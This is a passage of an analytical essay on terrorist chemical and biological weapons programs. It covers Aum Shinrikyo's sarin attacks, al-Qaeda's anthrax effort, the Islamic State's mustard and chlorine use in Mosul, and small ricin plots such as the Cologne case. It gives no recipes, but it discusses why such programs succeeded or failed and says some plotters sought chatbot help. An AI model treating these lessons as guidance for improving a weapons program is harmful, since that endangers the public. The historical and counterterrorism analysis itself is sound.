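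The factory never produced any sarin. Nakagawa blamed its two main managers, Murai and Kazuyoshi Takizawa, who he thought did not know how to run a project of that size. He also thought the factory would have succeeded given a few more years. That is possible, but Nakagawa had worked on the project himself, and his claim cannot be checked.

All the sarin that Aum used came from laboratories, where rank caused different problems. Murai assigned Tsuchiya four helpers whom Murai considered trustworthy, but all four outranked Tsuchiya, so he felt unable to refuse them. His superiors also kept interrupting him with new assignments, including making several illegal drugs. In most laboratories, the person who understood the chemistry would have had some say over who worked there and on what.

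In December 1993 the group made a second attempt on Ikeda's life. Takizawa warned Murai that the equipment Murai had designed for it would catch fire. Murai told him to build it anyway, and it caught fire during the attack. The attackers fled, and one of them, Tomomitsu Niimi, was so badly poisoned that he needed emergency treatment to survive. This is the clearest planning error in either program, because Takizawa had told Murai about the problem beforehand and Murai could have fixed it.

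The group learned from the accident that injured Niimi. His injuries made it clear that the material was dangerous, and the next attempt on this scale used a more careful design. In the biological program, a man had fallen into a vat and stayed healthy, but his colleagues went on attacking people with the contents. His good health suggested that the material was harmless, which was the more important lesson, but an accident that injures nobody is easy to overlook.

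In the attack that followed, in June 1994, Aum tried to kill judges in the city of Matsumoto who were about to rule on a lawsuit involving the group. Asahara ordered their deaths because he expected them to rule against it. On the night of June 27, his followers released sarin near the building where the judges lived, and a light wind carried the gas into neighboring homes. Eight people died, one of them years later, and about 200 were injured, but the judges survived. Killing them might not have won the case anyway, because the court could have appointed new judges.

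In the winter of 1994–95, the group also attacked individual opponents with VX, another nerve agent. Bleek describes these small attacks as consistent failures, as do Danzig and colleagues. That description is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own timeline, which lists one attack that killed a man Aum took for a police informer and two that injured people.

On January 1, 1995, newspapers reported that investigators had found traces of sarin production in the soil beside Aum's compound near Mount Fuji. The leaders expected a raid and ordered their staff to destroy the chemical stocks. Nakagawa recalled not sleeping for the first three days. The cleanup lasted until the end of February, and until then Tsuchiya and others were forbidden to do any chemical weapons work.

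The police planned a raid for March 22. Aum's leaders learned of it, and on March 18 they drew up a plan to release sarin in the subway, on lines that ran near police headquarters. Tsuchiya and Endo had to produce it in a hurry, partly from material that Nakagawa had hidden instead of destroying. The attack took place two days later. Thirteen people died, and more than 6,000 were counted as injured, although Danzig and colleagues think the number with serious physical injuries was probably a few hundred. They also believe the rush made the attack much less deadly than it would have been with proper preparation.

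Asahara seems to have hoped for a catastrophe that would prove his prophecies true and help him seize power. The *First Annual Report to The President and The Congress* (1999), from a terrorism advisory panel set up by the US Congress, also described the attack as groundwork for a revolt against the government. No revolt followed, and the police arrested Asahara and his chief aides. The group's last attacks were a few smaller ones that spring. Like the Rajneeshees, Aum hurt a great many people and lost what it had been trying to protect.

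### How the group got so many chances

Aum was able to repeat its mistakes for five years partly because the police did not stop it. They had an Aum badge from Sakamoto's apartment in 1989. When neighbors complained about the smell in Tokyo in 1993, officers took samples, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the attack in Matsumoto, investigators concentrated on Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had some chemicals at home, although he was a victim himself and his wife was in a coma.

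Carelessness only partly explains this. Japanese law gave religious organizations wide protection, and the police were divided into separate local forces. No law prohibited making poison gas, so investigators could not prosecute Aum for that alone, even after they found the traces near Mount Fuji. The police finally planned their raid because a fingerprint had tied a member to a kidnapping.

Yet whenever the police came near, even by accident, they greatly disrupted Aum's programs. The arrests over the land purchase shut down both programs in 1990, and the January 1995 press report led the group to destroy most of its stocks. Global Security Newswire quoted Danzig as saying, "Paranoia is an important disruptive factor to be considered in these programs." Danzig and colleagues add that fear of the police changed Aum's timing and methods but never its basic decision to pursue these weapons.

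Police pressure also helped bring on the subway attack. The case shows that a threatened group may act early with whatever it has, and that a raid is dangerous when its target knows about it in advance. This does not mean the authorities should have held back, because the researchers judged that an attack at a time of Aum's choosing would have been worse.

Bleek suggests that a firm response to Aum's lesser crimes might have prevented the greater ones. The group went from hiding a death to killing a member, then killing a family, then attacking crowds, and at each stage it saw that it faced few consequences. His claim is hard to prove from a single case, but the police could have investigated a lawyer's disappearance without any knowledge of germs or nerve agents.

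### Why the two programs fared differently

Danzig and colleagues think Aum's chemical program did better than its biological program partly because Tsuchiya was good at his job and Endo was not, but they also see deeper reasons. In their view, a trained chemist could learn most of what Tsuchiya needed from published work, whereas Endo's task depended much more on experience he had never had. They add that Aum could get engineering knowledge and materials more easily for chemistry than for biology.

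Aum generally knew what its chemists had made and how dangerous it was, but it never reliably knew this about Endo's biological products, so his excuses were harder to refute. Global Security Newswire reports that leaders often exaggerated the progress of their favorite projects to please Asahara. Such exaggeration does the most damage when others cannot easily check the work, as was the case with Endo's.

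This comparison involves only one chemist and one virologist, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from their fields and how much from the men themselves. Written knowledge was enough for Tsuchiya's laboratory, but the factory failed despite $30 million and a hundred workers, so in chemistry too the group lacked something it could not look up.

Missing facts explain very little of Aum's record, which suggests that bad choices explain more of it. The group had access to the scientific literature and educated people to read it, and its own members already had the facts that would have helped its leaders most. Takizawa knew that the equipment would burn, Nakagawa suspected that the anthrax was harmless, and the group could have learned from a calendar that Sakamoto would be at home.

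Bad choices explain much of what went wrong, including the useless factory, the attacks with untested material and the attempt to win a court case by murder. But they don't explain why the chemical weapons killed people and the biological ones didn't, because Murai was just as reckless with Tsuchiya's work as Asahara was with Endo's. The chemists did better mostly because they were more skilled and got better feedback. Bad management determined how much time and money Aum wasted on the biological program, and it probably lowered the death toll of the chemical one. It is much less certain that good management would have made Endo's weapons work.

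Some commentators give more weight to the group's strangeness. Security analyst Steven Bucci wrote in Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011) that Aum could have done far more damage if it had not been "a little crazy," and that only luck and odd internal dynamics had prevented that damage. His view is plausible for the chemical program, where the group had a working weapon and used it badly.

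But we can't assume that a saner Aum would have run the same programs with fewer mistakes. Danzig and colleagues observe that the hierarchy that distorted the programs had also made it easy to start, fund and staff them. Takizawa obeyed Murai, whose authority came from Asahara, and so built equipment that he expected to burn. A group whose members felt free to argue would have made fewer mistakes of this kind, but its members might also have questioned the plan to poison Tokyo between the lost election and the first attack.

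## The chemical and biological programs of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Aum Shinrikyo had five years, a lot of money and police who mostly left it alone. Al-Qaeda, the jihadist organization that carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, worked on biological weapons in Afghanistan for about two and a half years on very little money, and had none it could use when it lost its refuge there. The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, held the city of Mosul for three years and used chemical weapons dozens of times, but the weapons killed few people. The two groups shared much of their ideology and some of their members, so comparing them helps show how much depended on territory, time and the attention of leaders.

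### How al-Qaeda took up the idea

Al-Qaeda first looked for unconventional weapons in Sudan in the early 1990s. Jamal al-Fadl, one of its founding members, later testified about a deal there to buy uranium for $1.5 million. Harmouch (2025) writes in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that the group paid for the uranium and that tests showed it was genuine, but Dass writes in *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the outcome of the deal is unknown. Accounts of al-Qaeda's weapons work often differ in this way.

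Al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons later. In 1998 its leader, Osama bin Laden, declared that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. According to Dass, the Egyptian physician Ayman al-Zawahiri merged his group with al-Qaeda that year and took charge of the biological work.

The best evidence of the leaders' reasoning comes from two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the American invasion. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna discuss the files in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In April 1999 al-Zawahiri wrote to Atef that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because "the enemy" kept warning how easy they were to make. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he was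 thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who had given an alarming demonstration on television in 1997. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, thought al-Qaeda had taken the idea from Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway. Both may have played a part, but al-Zawahiri's message is more direct evidence for the influence of the warnings. Asahara had come to suspect that such warnings were a trick, but al-Zawahiri seems to have believed them.

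He also recognized his own group's weakness. He told Atef that looking for a specialist was "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way," so he evidently understood that reading alone would not be enough. But when the project began the next month, its budget was only $2,000 to $4,000.

### Two specialists in two years

The first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. His letters to al-Zawahiri later turned up in an unfinished laboratory near Kandahar and a nearby training camp. They describe a 1999 trip to Europe on which he failed to get either the organism he wanted or vaccines to protect the staff. He complained that he had too little money and asked for more so he could try another country.

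In 2000 al-Zawahiri dismissed Rauf, unhappy with his results and his attitude. Pita and Gunaratna learned this from members of the intelligence service that had arrested and questioned Rauf, so it is weaker evidence than his letters. If it is true, al-Qaeda's leaders replaced a man who was failing, which Asahara never did with Endo.

Al-Qaeda, like Aum, chose from people it already trusted, and it found Rauf's successor through personal contacts. Atef asked Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, and Mohammed asked an Indonesian known as Hambali, the operational leader of the Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiya. Hambali recommended Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from a university in California. Sufaat was less qualified than Rauf. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*,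 describes him as unqualified for microbiological work and says he achieved nothing.

Sufaat also lent his apartment to two of the future September 11 hijackers and took part in bombing churches in Indonesia in December 2000 before he left for Afghanistan, so he had several months in the laboratory at most. According to Harmouch, he told al-Qaeda's leaders that his work had succeeded. If so, they shared Asahara's problem of depending on one man's account of his own results.

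The American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. Sufaat fled to Pakistan and then to Indonesia, where he asked a relative of Hambali's at a microbiology institute to help him start again, but the relative refused. That December, Malaysian police arrested Sufaat and Pakistan's intelligence service arrested Rauf.

### How the separate efforts related

Dass divides al-Qaeda's program into three parts. Bin Laden oversaw the search for nuclear material, al-Zawahiri oversaw the anthrax work, and small training camps in Afghanistan experimented with poisons. The camps' leaders chose their own projects. The best-known camp, run by an Egyptian chemical engineer called Abu Khabab, took four or five trainees at a time and tested gas on rabbits and dogs. Abu Khabab thought nuclear and biological weapons were a waste of time. Al-Qaeda's leaders kept these projects apart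 for secrecy, which also prevented people in one project from correcting mistakes in another.

The camps and local cells could develop plots largely on their own, but they usually needed the leaders' approval to carry them out, which the leaders sometimes refused. José Padilla, an American recruit, proposed setting off a radiological bomb, but Mohammed rejected the idea as "a little too complicated." In 2003 al-Zawahiri called off a poison gas attack on the New York subway, saying he had something better in mind. Dass adds that bin Laden worried about how such attacks would look to ordinary Muslims. So al-Qaeda's lack of chemical and biological attacks was partly its leaders' choice, although it is unknown whether the plots they stopped would have worked.

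### Alarmed and sceptical readings

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen makes the best-known case for alarm in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010). After 2001 he led the US government's effort to find out what unconventional weapons al-Qaeda had. He describes a patient, systematic program, run from the top and meant to kill on a very large scale. He suggests that counterterrorism may have prevented an attack by disrupting the program, or that the leaders may have been unwilling to settle for anything smaller than September 11. He has little doubt that they could have carried out small attacks with crude materials if they had wanted to, but he accepts that some of their threats may have been bluster.

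Leitenberg, a longtime critic of official warnings about bioterrorism, reviews much the same history and describes a "mildly serious effort" that the group carried out badly and without result. He points out that it never had a disease-causing form of the anthrax bacterium or anyone competent to work with it. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists also offered al-Zawahiri advice, but as far as Leitenberg knows, it did not help the biological work.

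Both men accept that al-Qaeda's leaders wanted anthrax as a weapon and never used it. They disagree mainly about what the program would have become if the invasion had not stopped it.

American officials gave conflicting accounts of al-Qaeda's progress. In February 2002 General Tommy Franks, the American commander in Afghanistan, reported that searches of more than 110 sites had found no evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon. A year later Tenet told the Senate that bin Laden had a sophisticated biological weapons capability. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the program had been further along than intelligence agencies had thought. But the agencies had known very little about it before the invasion, so almost any discovery would have put it ahead of their estimates. Pita and Gunaratna trace the commission's conclusion to Rauf's letters, which mostly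 describe his failures. The commission also relied on classified reports that outsiders cannot check.

Harmouch has recently revived the alarmed reading, arguing that al-Qaeda had both the ambition and the technical ability, and that American pressure prevented an attack. Some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She writes that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax, but Rauf's own letters report that he could not get what he needed. She says al-Qaeda assigned Padilla to build his bomb, but Dass reports that Mohammed rejected the plan. She also describes a 2004 plot in Jordan as a near miss with 20 tons of industrial toxins. Leitenberg got a list of the chemicals from Jordanian government agencies and found that nearly all of them were for explosives. Later in the article, Harmouch herself attributes the anthrax project's failure to a gap in capability.

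Her argument about present conditions is stronger. United Nations monitors reported up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps in Afghanistan in 2024, and American officials admit that they can see less there than before their troops left. Senior figures in the group have also continued to write about these weapons. But she concedes that direct evidence of current work is limited, and al-Qaeda's own claims are weak evidence. Aimen Dean, who worked in its weapons program and later became a British agent, believed that the group spread false stories about having nuclear weapons to mislead the CIA.

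The public record supports Leitenberg's view of what al-Qaeda had achieved by 2001. It is much harder to judge what the group would have achieved with another five years, because the Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk succeeded in that time and Aum did not. But more time would have allowed al-Zawahiri to dismiss Sufaat too and look for someone better, as he had already shown he was willing to do. Mowatt-Larssen is therefore right that the interruption mattered, even if the project was a poor one.

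### What Mosul made possible

The Islamic State inherited some of al-Qaeda's experience with poisons. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian who founded its predecessor in Iraq, had trained at Abu Khabab's camp. After his death in 2006, his followers carried out about 20 bombings with chlorine. In *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017), also published by the Combating Terrorism Center, Columb Strack writes that the chlorine frightened people but made the bombs no deadlier. The campaign ended in 2007, and Dass thinks the program was dormant from 2008 to 2014, when the whole group was weak.

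Work on chemical weapons revived after the Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014. UNITAD, a UN team set up to gather evidence of the group's crimes in Iraq, reports in *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* that the group took over the city's university and used its laboratories and stores as a center for making chemical weapons. The group also controlled industrial sites that held large stocks of chemicals.

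The Islamic State could also run the work much as a government would. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, a report on a 2023 UNITAD briefing, describes a weapons committee with a budget of more than $1 million a month and over 1,000 fighters on its payroll. Those figures cover all kinds of weapons, but the investigators said that hundreds of people worked on the chemical ones. The group advertised for scientists, while al-Qaeda had to look for specialists in secret.

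Suleiman al-Afari, one of those who ran the program, was working for an Iraqi government ministry in Mosul when the Islamic State took the city and offered him a job supervising chemical weapons production. "I was afraid that I would lose my job," he later said in an interview that Dass quotes. He was a prisoner by then and had good reason to sound reluctant, but his story is believable. People who lack the conviction to join a secret cell may still work for an armed group once it has become the local government.

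Researchers disagree about how skilled the program's staff were. UNITAD's team leader called the program the most sophisticated yet developed by any non-state group. Leitenberg thinks a single Frenchman was probably responsible for the group's main success, and he regards reports that it had other experts as muddled or false. Strack accepts that the group recruited foreigners and people who had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons program, but he thinks the Iraqis were probably junior staff and that others have overstated their importance. Most of this evidence would fit a program with a few skilled people and several hundred unskilled ones.

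In its first year, the Islamic State's program relied on captured industrial chemicals, mainly chlorine. By the summer of 2015 the group was making poor-quality sulfur mustard, a blistering agent banned by international treaty, and firing it at its enemies. The group also looked into anthrax, but UNITAD found no evidence that it used biological agents in any attack.

### How often the group used chemical weapons, and with what effect

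Nobody has an exact count of the attacks. Strack's list comes from local news and social media, and many of its entries are unverified. In *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2018), Markus Binder, Jillian Quigley and Herbert Tinsley of START rejected more of these reports than Strack did. UNITAD looked only at Iraq.

| | Area and period | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strack | Iraq and Syria, 2014 to October 2017 | 76 recorded |
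| Binder, Quigley and Tinsley | Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | possibly 37 |
| UNITAD's 2023 briefing | Iraq, 2014 to 2017 | at least 13, with 35 more unconfirmed |

UNITAD's confirmed and unconfirmed attacks total 48, the same number that Strack lists for Iraq. UNITAD may have started from the same press reports as Strack and confirmed about a quarter of them. Leitenberg suspects that Strack's total is inflated because both the Syrian government and the Islamic State had an interest in exaggerating. This is plausible for the Syrian government, which blamed rebels for its own chlorine attacks. It is less plausible for the Islamic State, because Binder, Quigley and Tinsley found no mention of chemical weapons in more than 80 issues of its magazines.

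IDSA's *OPCW Probe Implicates ISIL in 2015 Chemical Attack on Syria* (2024) reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Islamic State responsible for a mustard gas attack on the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015. It was the first time the OPCW had blamed a chemical attack in Syria on anyone other than a government.

The worst attack that UNITAD describes took place on March 8, 2016, in Taza Khurmatu, a mainly Shia Turkmen town in northern Iraq. Two children died, and thousands of people sought treatment. Most other attacks did much less harm. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported a typical one from Mosul that injured several soldiers.

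Estimates of the total harm depend on who counts as a victim. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley found good evidence of only one death and 39 injuries from mustard. Yönt reports in *UN Investigative Team Presents Report on ISIL Activities in Iraq* that UNITAD had identified more than 3,000 victims by the end of 2021. The larger figure probably includes many people with milder symptoms, most of them presumably from Taza Khurmatu. An Iraqi judge investigating the attack there also attributes later cancers and miscarriages to it, which would be hard to prove or rule out. Leitenberg wrote in 2018 that there were no reported deaths. The deaths of the two children show that he was wrong, but deaths were very few.

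The Islamic State killed very large numbers of people by ordinary means, far more than it killed with chemical weapons. Strack judges that its chemical weapons were no deadlier than conventional shells and that their main effect was on morale. Al-Afari similarly described the program as "more about creating horror." But UNITAD says the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, personally ordered the chemical attack on Taza Khurmatu to cause as many casualties as possible.

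In 2018, Binder, Quigley and Tinsley thought the group's chemical weapons program might be the low-priority pet project of a few members, because the group's propaganda did not mention chemical weapons. UNITAD later found records showing that al-Baghdadi had authorized the use of these weapons and approved bonuses for the soldiers who used them, so the program was more than a pet project. It could still have been a low priority, since a leader can approve something without giving it much time. The absence of chemical weapons from the propaganda remains unexplained.

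### Air strikes and the loss of territory

The United States tried to destroy the program by killing or capturing the people who ran it. An air strike in January 2015 killed Salih al-Sabawi, an engineer who had worked in Saddam's program, but the group began using mustard about six months later. In February 2016 American special forces captured al-Afari, who had worked under al-Sabawi. He gave his interrogators names and locations, and further air strikes followed. Yet Strack's monthly count of attacks peaked at eight in April 2016. The group may have been using up weapons it had already made, or others may have taken over al-Afari's work.

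Losing Mosul did more lasting damage. Iraqi forces cut the city off in late 2016, and Strack recorded the group's last chemical attack in Syria in January 2017. The chemical attacks in Iraq stopped in June, as the group lost the city. Strack found none in the next three months, although the group was fighting for its survival in Raqqa, its Syrian capital. He concludes that it had no backup production site. American officials believed it was forming a new chemical weapons team near the Iraq-Syria border, but that team had carried out no known attacks by the time he wrote.

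The effects of losing territory are hard to separate from those of the air strikes. Strack thinks the strikes had already weakened the program badly and made it harder to hide. He also suggests that armed drones, which the group began using systematically in early 2017, took over part of the role of chemical weapons.

### Territory, time and attention compared

Al-Qaeda's project lasted about 29 months, from May 1999 to October 2001. The Islamic State held Mosul for about 36 months and was using mustard agent after 13 or 14, so a lack of time doesn't explain why al-Qaeda achieved so much less.

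Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had different kinds of safe haven. In Afghanistan, the Taliban government protected al-Qaeda from arrest, but the group still had to send people abroad to find staff and materials. In Mosul, the Islamic State captured a university, industrial stocks and a workforce that needed wages. The camps in Afghanistan that Harmouch describes in her warning resemble al-Qaeda's old refuge much more than Mosul.

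A weakness of this comparison is that al-Qaeda's main project was biological while the Islamic State's was chemical. Aum had also done much better with chemistry than with biology, so al-Qaeda might have failed to make anthrax weapons even in Mosul. Dass blames both groups' failure to carry out larger attacks mainly on a lack of technical skill and the difficulty of getting materials. But both problems depended partly on territory and partly on how much the leaders were willing to spend.

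Central control does not explain much either. A budget and a staff seem to have mattered more than a leader's close attention. Al-Zawahiri ran the anthrax project himself, and it produced nothing. Dass believes the Islamic State's program was fairly decentralized after 2014, although UNITAD's evidence suggests more control from the top. Either way, the group's fighters used chemical weapons in several provinces at once.

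Ability alone does not determine whether a group will use chemical or biological weapons. *Islamic State and Al-Nusra* (Chapman, 2017) compares the Islamic State with al-Nusra, a rival jihadist group in Syria. Both could carry out basic chemical attacks and had the same religious justifications for them, but their patterns of use differed.

### Error or sensible preference

A small chemical or biological program may be a planning error, or it may show that leaders preferred weapons that already worked. The second explanation mostly fits the Islamic State. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study of how the group adopts new technology, Broekaert and Clarke describe how it made its vehicle bombs deadlier through trial and error. Their quality fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul because so many of the engineers had died. A group with few engineers had good reason not to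 move many of them to a weapon that was killing hardly anyone. The group lost some specialists through its chemical program, which also attracted air strikes, but the program used what the group had captured and spread fear among enemy troops. The group seems to have abandoned the program when it was no longer worth the trouble.

Al-Qaeda is harder to judge. It had killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11 without chemical or biological weapons. Jemaah Islamiya, which had supplied al-Qaeda's second anthrax specialist, killed 202 people in Bali the next year with ordinary bombs. Anyone who talked such groups out of using germs, whether a colleague or an AI model, might only have sent them back to explosives.

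Whether al-Qaeda planned its anthrax project badly depends on how much its leaders wanted it to succeed. If it was a low-priority gamble, it was reasonable to commit only a few thousand dollars and an underqualified graduate, and they lost little when it failed. If it was a top priority, as Mowatt-Larssen believes, they planned it badly, because al-Zawahiri knew he needed a specialist but kept the first one short of money and replaced him with someone less qualified. The known budget covers only the start of the project, and later spending might show how much it mattered to them.

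Al-Qaeda's leaders may also have attacked the United States too early. Mowatt-Larssen thinks they probably meant to use biological or nuclear weapons in the campaign that would follow September 11. If so, they provoked an invasion before they had those weapons, and within weeks they had lost the laboratory. They had reason to expect some retaliation, because the United States had fired missiles at their camps in 1998 after they bombed two of its embassies. But those strikes had left the Taliban in power, so al-Qaeda's leaders may have expected to keep their base in Afghanistan.

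## Small groups and individuals, from 1972 to the present

Unlike al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, which had leaders, budgets and territory, many plotters had only a few friends and a shed or spare apartment. Their cases are short and often badly documented. Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, compared seven well-known cases and judged that two of them, attributed to the Weather Underground in 1970 and the Red Army Faction in 1980, were probably false reports. How far the other accounts can be trusted depends a good deal on whether the evidence ever came before a court.

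### R.I.S.E. in Chicago

Allan Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, were students at a Chicago city college who wanted to kill almost everyone on earth. *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a case study that dates the founding of their group to mid-November 1971. Schwandner wrote a six-page manifesto arguing that humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and that only a small, like-minded group living in harmony with nature should survive. He wanted eight couples to repopulate the world.

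According to Tucker, the two students later narrowed their target from the whole world to five states around Chicago. This made the plan even less coherent, because an attack on five states would have left billions of people elsewhere living in the way the manifesto objected to. The students had scaled down the plan without asking whether the smaller version still served their aim.

Police arrested them on January 18, 1972, about nine weeks after the group began. Petaque and Braden (1978) report in *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* that the group was charged with planning to put deadly bacteria into the city's water. Tucker writes that the discovery of their cultures ended the plot. The police also had an informant who knew the group well enough to explain three of the four letters in its name.

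Neither man faced trial that year, because both skipped bond in March and reportedly hijacked a private plane from Jamaica to Cuba. Pera came home in January 1975, surrendered, and received five years' probation. Schwandner never returned. In 1978 six hijackers whom Cuba had expelled told the FBI that he had died in prison four years earlier, and one of them said he had seen the prison's director beat Schwandner.

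With one defendant gone and the other on probation, the legal record shows little about how dangerous the pair were. Koerner notes that newspapers treated them as incompetent fools, but according to the case study they developed some agents that could have done grave damage. Both judgements may be right, because a person can do competent laboratory work for an absurd plan.

### The Minnesota Patriots Council

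The Minnesota Patriots Council, a group of antigovernment tax protesters, had a much smaller aim. Tucker lists their targets as tax officials, a deputy US marshal and local police. In 1991 some members became interested in ricin, a poison from a plant. The best record of what followed is the Eighth Circuit's federal appeal ruling, *United States of America, Appellee, v. Douglas Allen Baker, Appellant* (1996).

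Two of the men, Richard Oelrich and Dennis Henderson, talked about killing people with ricin. Advertisements in a newsletter Oelrich received promoted ricin as a "tool of justice" and a "Silent Death" for the enemies of the republic. The advertisements suggest that the poison's reputation was part of its appeal.

After making some, the men did very little with it. Henderson did not want it in his house, where there were small children, so he left it in his friend Scott Loverink's workshop for about two weeks. It also spent several months in Leroy Wheeler's shed, and by the spring of 1992 Douglas Baker had it. The ruling describes much talk about possible victims but no date or settled plan for an attack.

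People close to the men exposed them. The Southern Poverty Law Center's survey *The radical right and weapons of mass destruction* reports that Loverink went to a sheriff's office in 1991 and said that Henderson's group wanted to kill a deputy with ricin. In May 1992 Baker's wife, Colette, took the poison to a sheriff's office. According to the survey, her husband had been threatening to shoot her. Even so, more than two years passed before a grand jury charged anyone.

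Baker told the FBI that he had meant to sprinkle the powder on his cabbages as an insecticide. In February 1995, a jury convicted him and Wheeler, the first people convicted under the 1989 federal law on biological weapons. Each received 33 months in prison. Courts later sentenced Henderson to 37 months and Oelrich to 48.

The Eighth Circuit upheld Wheeler's conviction in 1996 but reversed Baker's and sent his case back to the lower court. Two of the three judges held that the evidence against Baker was sufficient but the joint trial had been unfair to him, because most of what the jury heard was admissible only against Wheeler. They also found no sign that Baker belonged to the conspiracy among Wheeler, Henderson and Oelrich. The third judge thought the trial court's warnings to the jury had been enough. The SPLC's account leaves out the reversal and presents all four men as members of one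 plot, which the appeals court did not find.

### The Cologne plot

In June 2018 German police arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian living in Cologne, and his German wife, Yasmin H. The most detailed account of the investigation is an article by the journalist Florian Flade, which the Combating Terrorism Center published that summer. It relies mostly on officials and prosecutors because the trial was still a year away.

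According to Flade, Sief Allah H. first wanted to go to Syria, probably to join the Islamic State. He tried twice in the fall of 2017 but got no farther than Turkey. He then began work on a bomb that would contain ricin, although specialists consider such a device very difficult to make. The judge at his trial said the couple had wanted to create "a climate of fear and uncertainty" in Germany (Taipei Times, 2020).

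Prosecutors said that at least two people with suspected links to the Islamic State had written to Sief Allah H. online, and that one had advised him on the poison and another had sent him information about explosives. Some later plotters used chatbots for this kind of help. Investigators also believe that he tested the poison on a hamster, which survived. They attributed this to how he ran the test, and a German official told Flade that the poison was potentially lethal. Nobody has reported what Sief Allah H. concluded from the result. If the official is right, the hamster's survival was misleading evidence about the poison, unlike the Aum member's coming out of the vat unharmed.

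The authorities had several chances to notice him. In December 2017 he reported his passport lost, which made officials suspect he had traveled to a war zone. In January his wife accused him of domestic violence in a quarrel that she said was about how to interpret Islam, then withdrew the complaint. Someone told the domestic intelligence service that he probably sympathized with the Islamic State. Then a foreign agency noticed his online purchases, and the Germans began to watch him. Flade says the agency was British, while Arab News' *Tunisian handed 10 years for ricin bomb plot in Germany* (2020) credits the CIA. Both agencies may have passed on a warning.

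A court in Düsseldorf accepted much of the prosecutors' case. It found Sief Allah H. guilty of manufacturing a biological weapon and preparing an attack, and sentenced him to ten years, according to the Associated Press' *German court convicts Islamist of ricin bomb plot* (2020). The Business Recorder reports that the court later sentenced his wife to eight years for helping him. Investigators had at first thought he was hiding his activities from her.

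The likely scale of the attack is much less certain. The judge said the couple had made enough ricin to kill up to 13,500 people in theory. *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of 'More Sophisticated' IS-inspired Attacks* (Jokinen, 2018) quotes a stronger claim that Herbert Reul, the state's interior minister, made before the trial, that it could have been "the biggest terrorist-attack Europe has witnessed." In the Minnesota case, a government witness had put the theoretical death toll at 126. Neither plot hurt anyone, and these death tolls are a poor guide to what either would have done, because reaching them would require every dose to reach a different person and kill.

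### The arrests in Gujarat

In November 2025 the anti-terrorism police of Gujarat, a state in western India, announced that they had arrested three men, one of them a doctor who had qualified in China. The police said the doctor was preparing ricin for a major attack and was in contact with a handler abroad who had links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. They said he had begun the work but not finished it, and that they had acted on information about him.

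These are investigators' allegations, and the men are presumed innocent unless a court convicts them. If the police are right, this case resembles the one in Cologne, which also had a distant adviser and a grand aim. The doctor would also be another educated man whose degree didn't teach him the skill he needed.

In one British case, the courts confirmed much less than the police had suspected. In January 2003 the police moved against a suspected al-Qaeda cell in London that they believed was planning to use ricin and other poisons. Flade reports that only one man, Kamel Bourgass, was convicted over the alleged plot, for conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives. All the other suspects who were charged were acquitted or had their trials abandoned. (Bourgass was already serving a life sentence for murdering a detective during his arrest.) Leitenberg dismisses all the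 reported al-Qaeda work on ricin in Britain and France as "either spurious or trivial." The Cologne conviction doesn't refute him, because it came two years after he wrote that and concerned a follower of the Islamic State. But it does show that the police are sometimes right, so the Gujarat case can't be judged until a court has ruled on it.

### Aims, reputations and exposure

R.I.S.E. is the most extreme case of an aim exceeding the means, since two teenagers set out to replace the human race. The Cologne couple, working from an apartment block, wanted to frighten a country of more than 80 million people. The Minnesota men are a partial exception, because they talked about killing particular officials. Their failure had more to do with indecision, since they acquired a poison but never seem to have decided what to do with it.

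Reputation seems to have influenced which weapons plotters chose. The SPLC lists 17 cases since 1993 in which extremists, nearly all of them from the American far right, sought or obtained chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Nine of the cases involved ricin, and the SPLC reports no victim killed with it in any of them. Ricin had been famous since 1978, when a Bulgarian agent used it to murder the dissident Georgi Markov in London. Some plotters may have chosen it for its fame and others because they could find information about it. These motives are hard to tell apart, since people write more about a famous poison.

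Exposure usually came through other people. In the Minnesota case, it came through a friend and a wife. The SPLC's list also includes a Florida man whose former roommate turned him in, and a Tennessee man who told an informant that he was looking for radioactive material. In Maine in 2008, Amber Cummings shot dead her abusive husband, James, and the police who answered her call found radioactive material and instructions for a bomb in the house. Purchases exposed the Cologne plot and, in 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio whose order for plague bacteria made federal health officials suspicious.

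Relatives, roommates and friends often know that someone is angry, violent or obsessed, even if they cannot easily judge whether a weapon would work. The people who came forward in these cases did not need to understand the science. Unlike Asahara's followers, most of them also had ordinary lives outside the plot and did not need a leader's approval.

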